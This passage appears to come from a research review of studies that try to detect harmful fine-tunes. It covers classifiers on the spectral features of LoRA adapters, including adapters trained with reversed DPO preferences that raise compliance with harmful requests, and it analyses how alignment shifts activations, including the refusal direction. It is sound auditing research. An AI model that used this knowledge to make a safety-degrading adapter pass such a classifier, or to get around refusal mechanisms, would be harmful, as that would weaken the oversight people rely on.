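Paul computed the norms, stable rank, entropy effective rank and several related quantities for the query and value matrices of all 28 layers. The features also included cosines between the adapter's strongest output directions and those of an average healthy adapter.

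The classifier's score was the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 1.00 for healthy against altered adapters and for every pair of categories, including the two kinds of reversed DPO. But a classifier trained on the DPO adapters had an AUC of 0.00 on adapters built from activations, meaning it rated all of them healthier than every DPO adapter.

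That failure has at least two possible causes. Unlike the trained adapters, the ones built from activations were effectively rank one, so their spectra differed for a reason unrelated to any objective. They also made the model produce incoherent text, so they may be a poor example of a second method. Either way, an auditor could not use this classifier on an adapter of unknown origin.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look because the test sets had only two to five adapters per class. The comparison of the two reversed objectives used five test adapters in total, presumably three of one and two of the other, and random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. The test set for comparing healthy and altered adapters had 11. If three were healthy, random scores would separate the classes perfectly one time in 165, so luck is an unlikely explanation there.

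But every healthy adapter was trained with SFT, so the classifier could have learned to tell SFT from DPO rather than to detect harmful intent. A matched control would have used DPO on the same pairs with the preferences in the correct order.

The DPO adapters are not independent of one another either. All of them used the same random seed and 200 training examples per objective, and they differed mainly in training length, from 50 to 2,000 steps, so they are more like snapshots of two training runs than 14 separate runs. A test adapter may have been easy to classify because the classifier's training set included a slightly shorter or longer version of it. The two objectives also used different text, so the classifier may have separated the adapters by their training data rather than their objective.

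### Does this conflict with the swapped-preference result?

Altaf found that DPO on real preferences and DPO with half the labels swapped gave almost the same average spectrum. Paul's classifier results seem to contradict this, but the two studies measured different things.

Altaf compared averages over all matrices, while Paul's classifier used each layer's values separately. Suppose one update has stable ranks of 2 and 6 in two layers and another has 6 and 2. Both average 4, but a classifier given the values for each layer can tell them apart. The two studies agree on averages. In Paul's pilot study, the adapter trained for 600 steps had an average stable rank and entropy effective rank within 4% of the healthy average, but the classifier still identified it.

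Paul's features also include directions, which no rank measure can capture. In the classifier, the direction features had on average ten times the weight of shape features such as stable rank. This factor is only a rough guide, because the weights depend on how the features are scaled. It fits Altaf's finding that data affect an update's direction much more than its shape. Paul also analyzed the full updates and found that the main axis of variation separated the two DPO objectives and was unrelated to the number of steps. Paul inconsistently reports the number of adapters in this analysis, giving 14 in the methods section and 18 in the results.

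There is some evidence that the shape of the singular value spectrum alone can distinguish training objectives. In a preliminary test on six DPO adapters, four trained on one objective and two on another, stable rank and the entropy measures each separated the two groups perfectly. Random scores would do the same one time in 15. Stable rank also has little room to vary when r = 8.

Overfitting is easy here because there are far more features than adapters. Two matrices in each of 28 layers, with at least seven features per matrix, give about 400 features per adapter, and the largest training set had 23 adapters. Almost any training set that small can be separated perfectly with that many features, so the claim can be judged only on the few adapters held back for testing.

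Neither study shows whether a per-layer spectral signature of a preference objective persists when the seed and data change. A suitable experiment would use DPO to train many adapters on the same pairs, with the labels correct, all reversed, or reversed for half the pairs, and with several seeds for each condition. The classifier would then have to classify adapters trained with seeds and pairs held out from its own training.

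Paul also reports a rank correlation of 0.72, over 24 adapters, between the classifier's score and how often the model complies with harmful requests. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between the healthy and DPO groups. Among the adapters with reversed harmlessness preferences, the norm of the update predicted compliance almost perfectly (0.99), but so did the number of training steps (0.986), so the norm may only reflect how long the training lasted.

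### How a chat template changed the rank of an activation shift

Unlike weight updates, activations depend on the prompt, which complicates measuring them. Nakamura ran 200 harmful requests through three base models and their aligned versions, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and computed the 95% energy rank of the differences.

Researchers usually compare an aligned model with its base model by giving the aligned model its chat template (the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends) and the base model plain text. The difference between the models then mixes the effects of alignment and the markers. When Nakamura used the template for both models, the energy rank fell by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

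Matching the template corrects the rank but not the direction. Alignment also shifts the activations for harmless requests, and this common shift dominates the strongest direction. Nakamura removes it with a difference-in-differences, which subtracts the average shift on harmless requests from the shift on each harmful one. Suppose that along some direction alignment moves the activation from 2 to 9 on a harmful request, and from 2 to 7 on harmless ones:

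$$(9-2)-(7-2)=2$$

Only 2 of the 7 units of change are specific to the harmful request. The table gives the energy rank under each treatment, averaged over layers. For the last column, Nakamura matched the template and then subtracted the average shift on the harmful requests.

| Model | Template for aligned model only | Template for both | Difference-in-differences | Own average removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
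| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 41 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 43 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 59 | 80 |

The figure of 12 for Llama is low because one shift common to all the harmful requests holds most of the energy. It rises to 78 when that shift is removed, so it is not a count of safety directions. For Qwen, the difference-in-differences has a higher rank than the uncorrected measurement. Each column measures something different, so a paper that reports one of these numbers has to state which measurement it used.

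Nakamura compared the strongest direction with the "refusal direction", the difference between the aligned model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. With the template matched, their cosine similarity was only 0.18 to 0.39. With the difference-in-differences, it rose to 0.77 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen. Part of this agreement follows from the calculation itself, because the average of the corrected differences is the refusal direction minus the same quantity in the base model. That average must be similar to the refusal direction unless the base model already separates harmful from harmless requests strongly.

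Nakamura also compared safety with non-safety content, which most work on safety subspaces does not do. Describing the shift that alignment causes on harmless requests takes 24 directions in Llama and 18 in Qwen, not many more than the 12 and 16 for harmful requests. Differences between English and French, or between questions and statements, take about 32 to 35 in Llama. Low rank is thus common to many simple concepts, and Nakamura says explicitly that it is not a signature of safety.

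Nakamura tested whether the recovered directions affect behaviour by comparing them with equal numbers of random directions in the running models. The recovered directions had a large effect on refusal, while the random ones had little. However, the order of the singular values was a poor guide to importance. In Llama, the second-strongest direction had almost no effect on its own.
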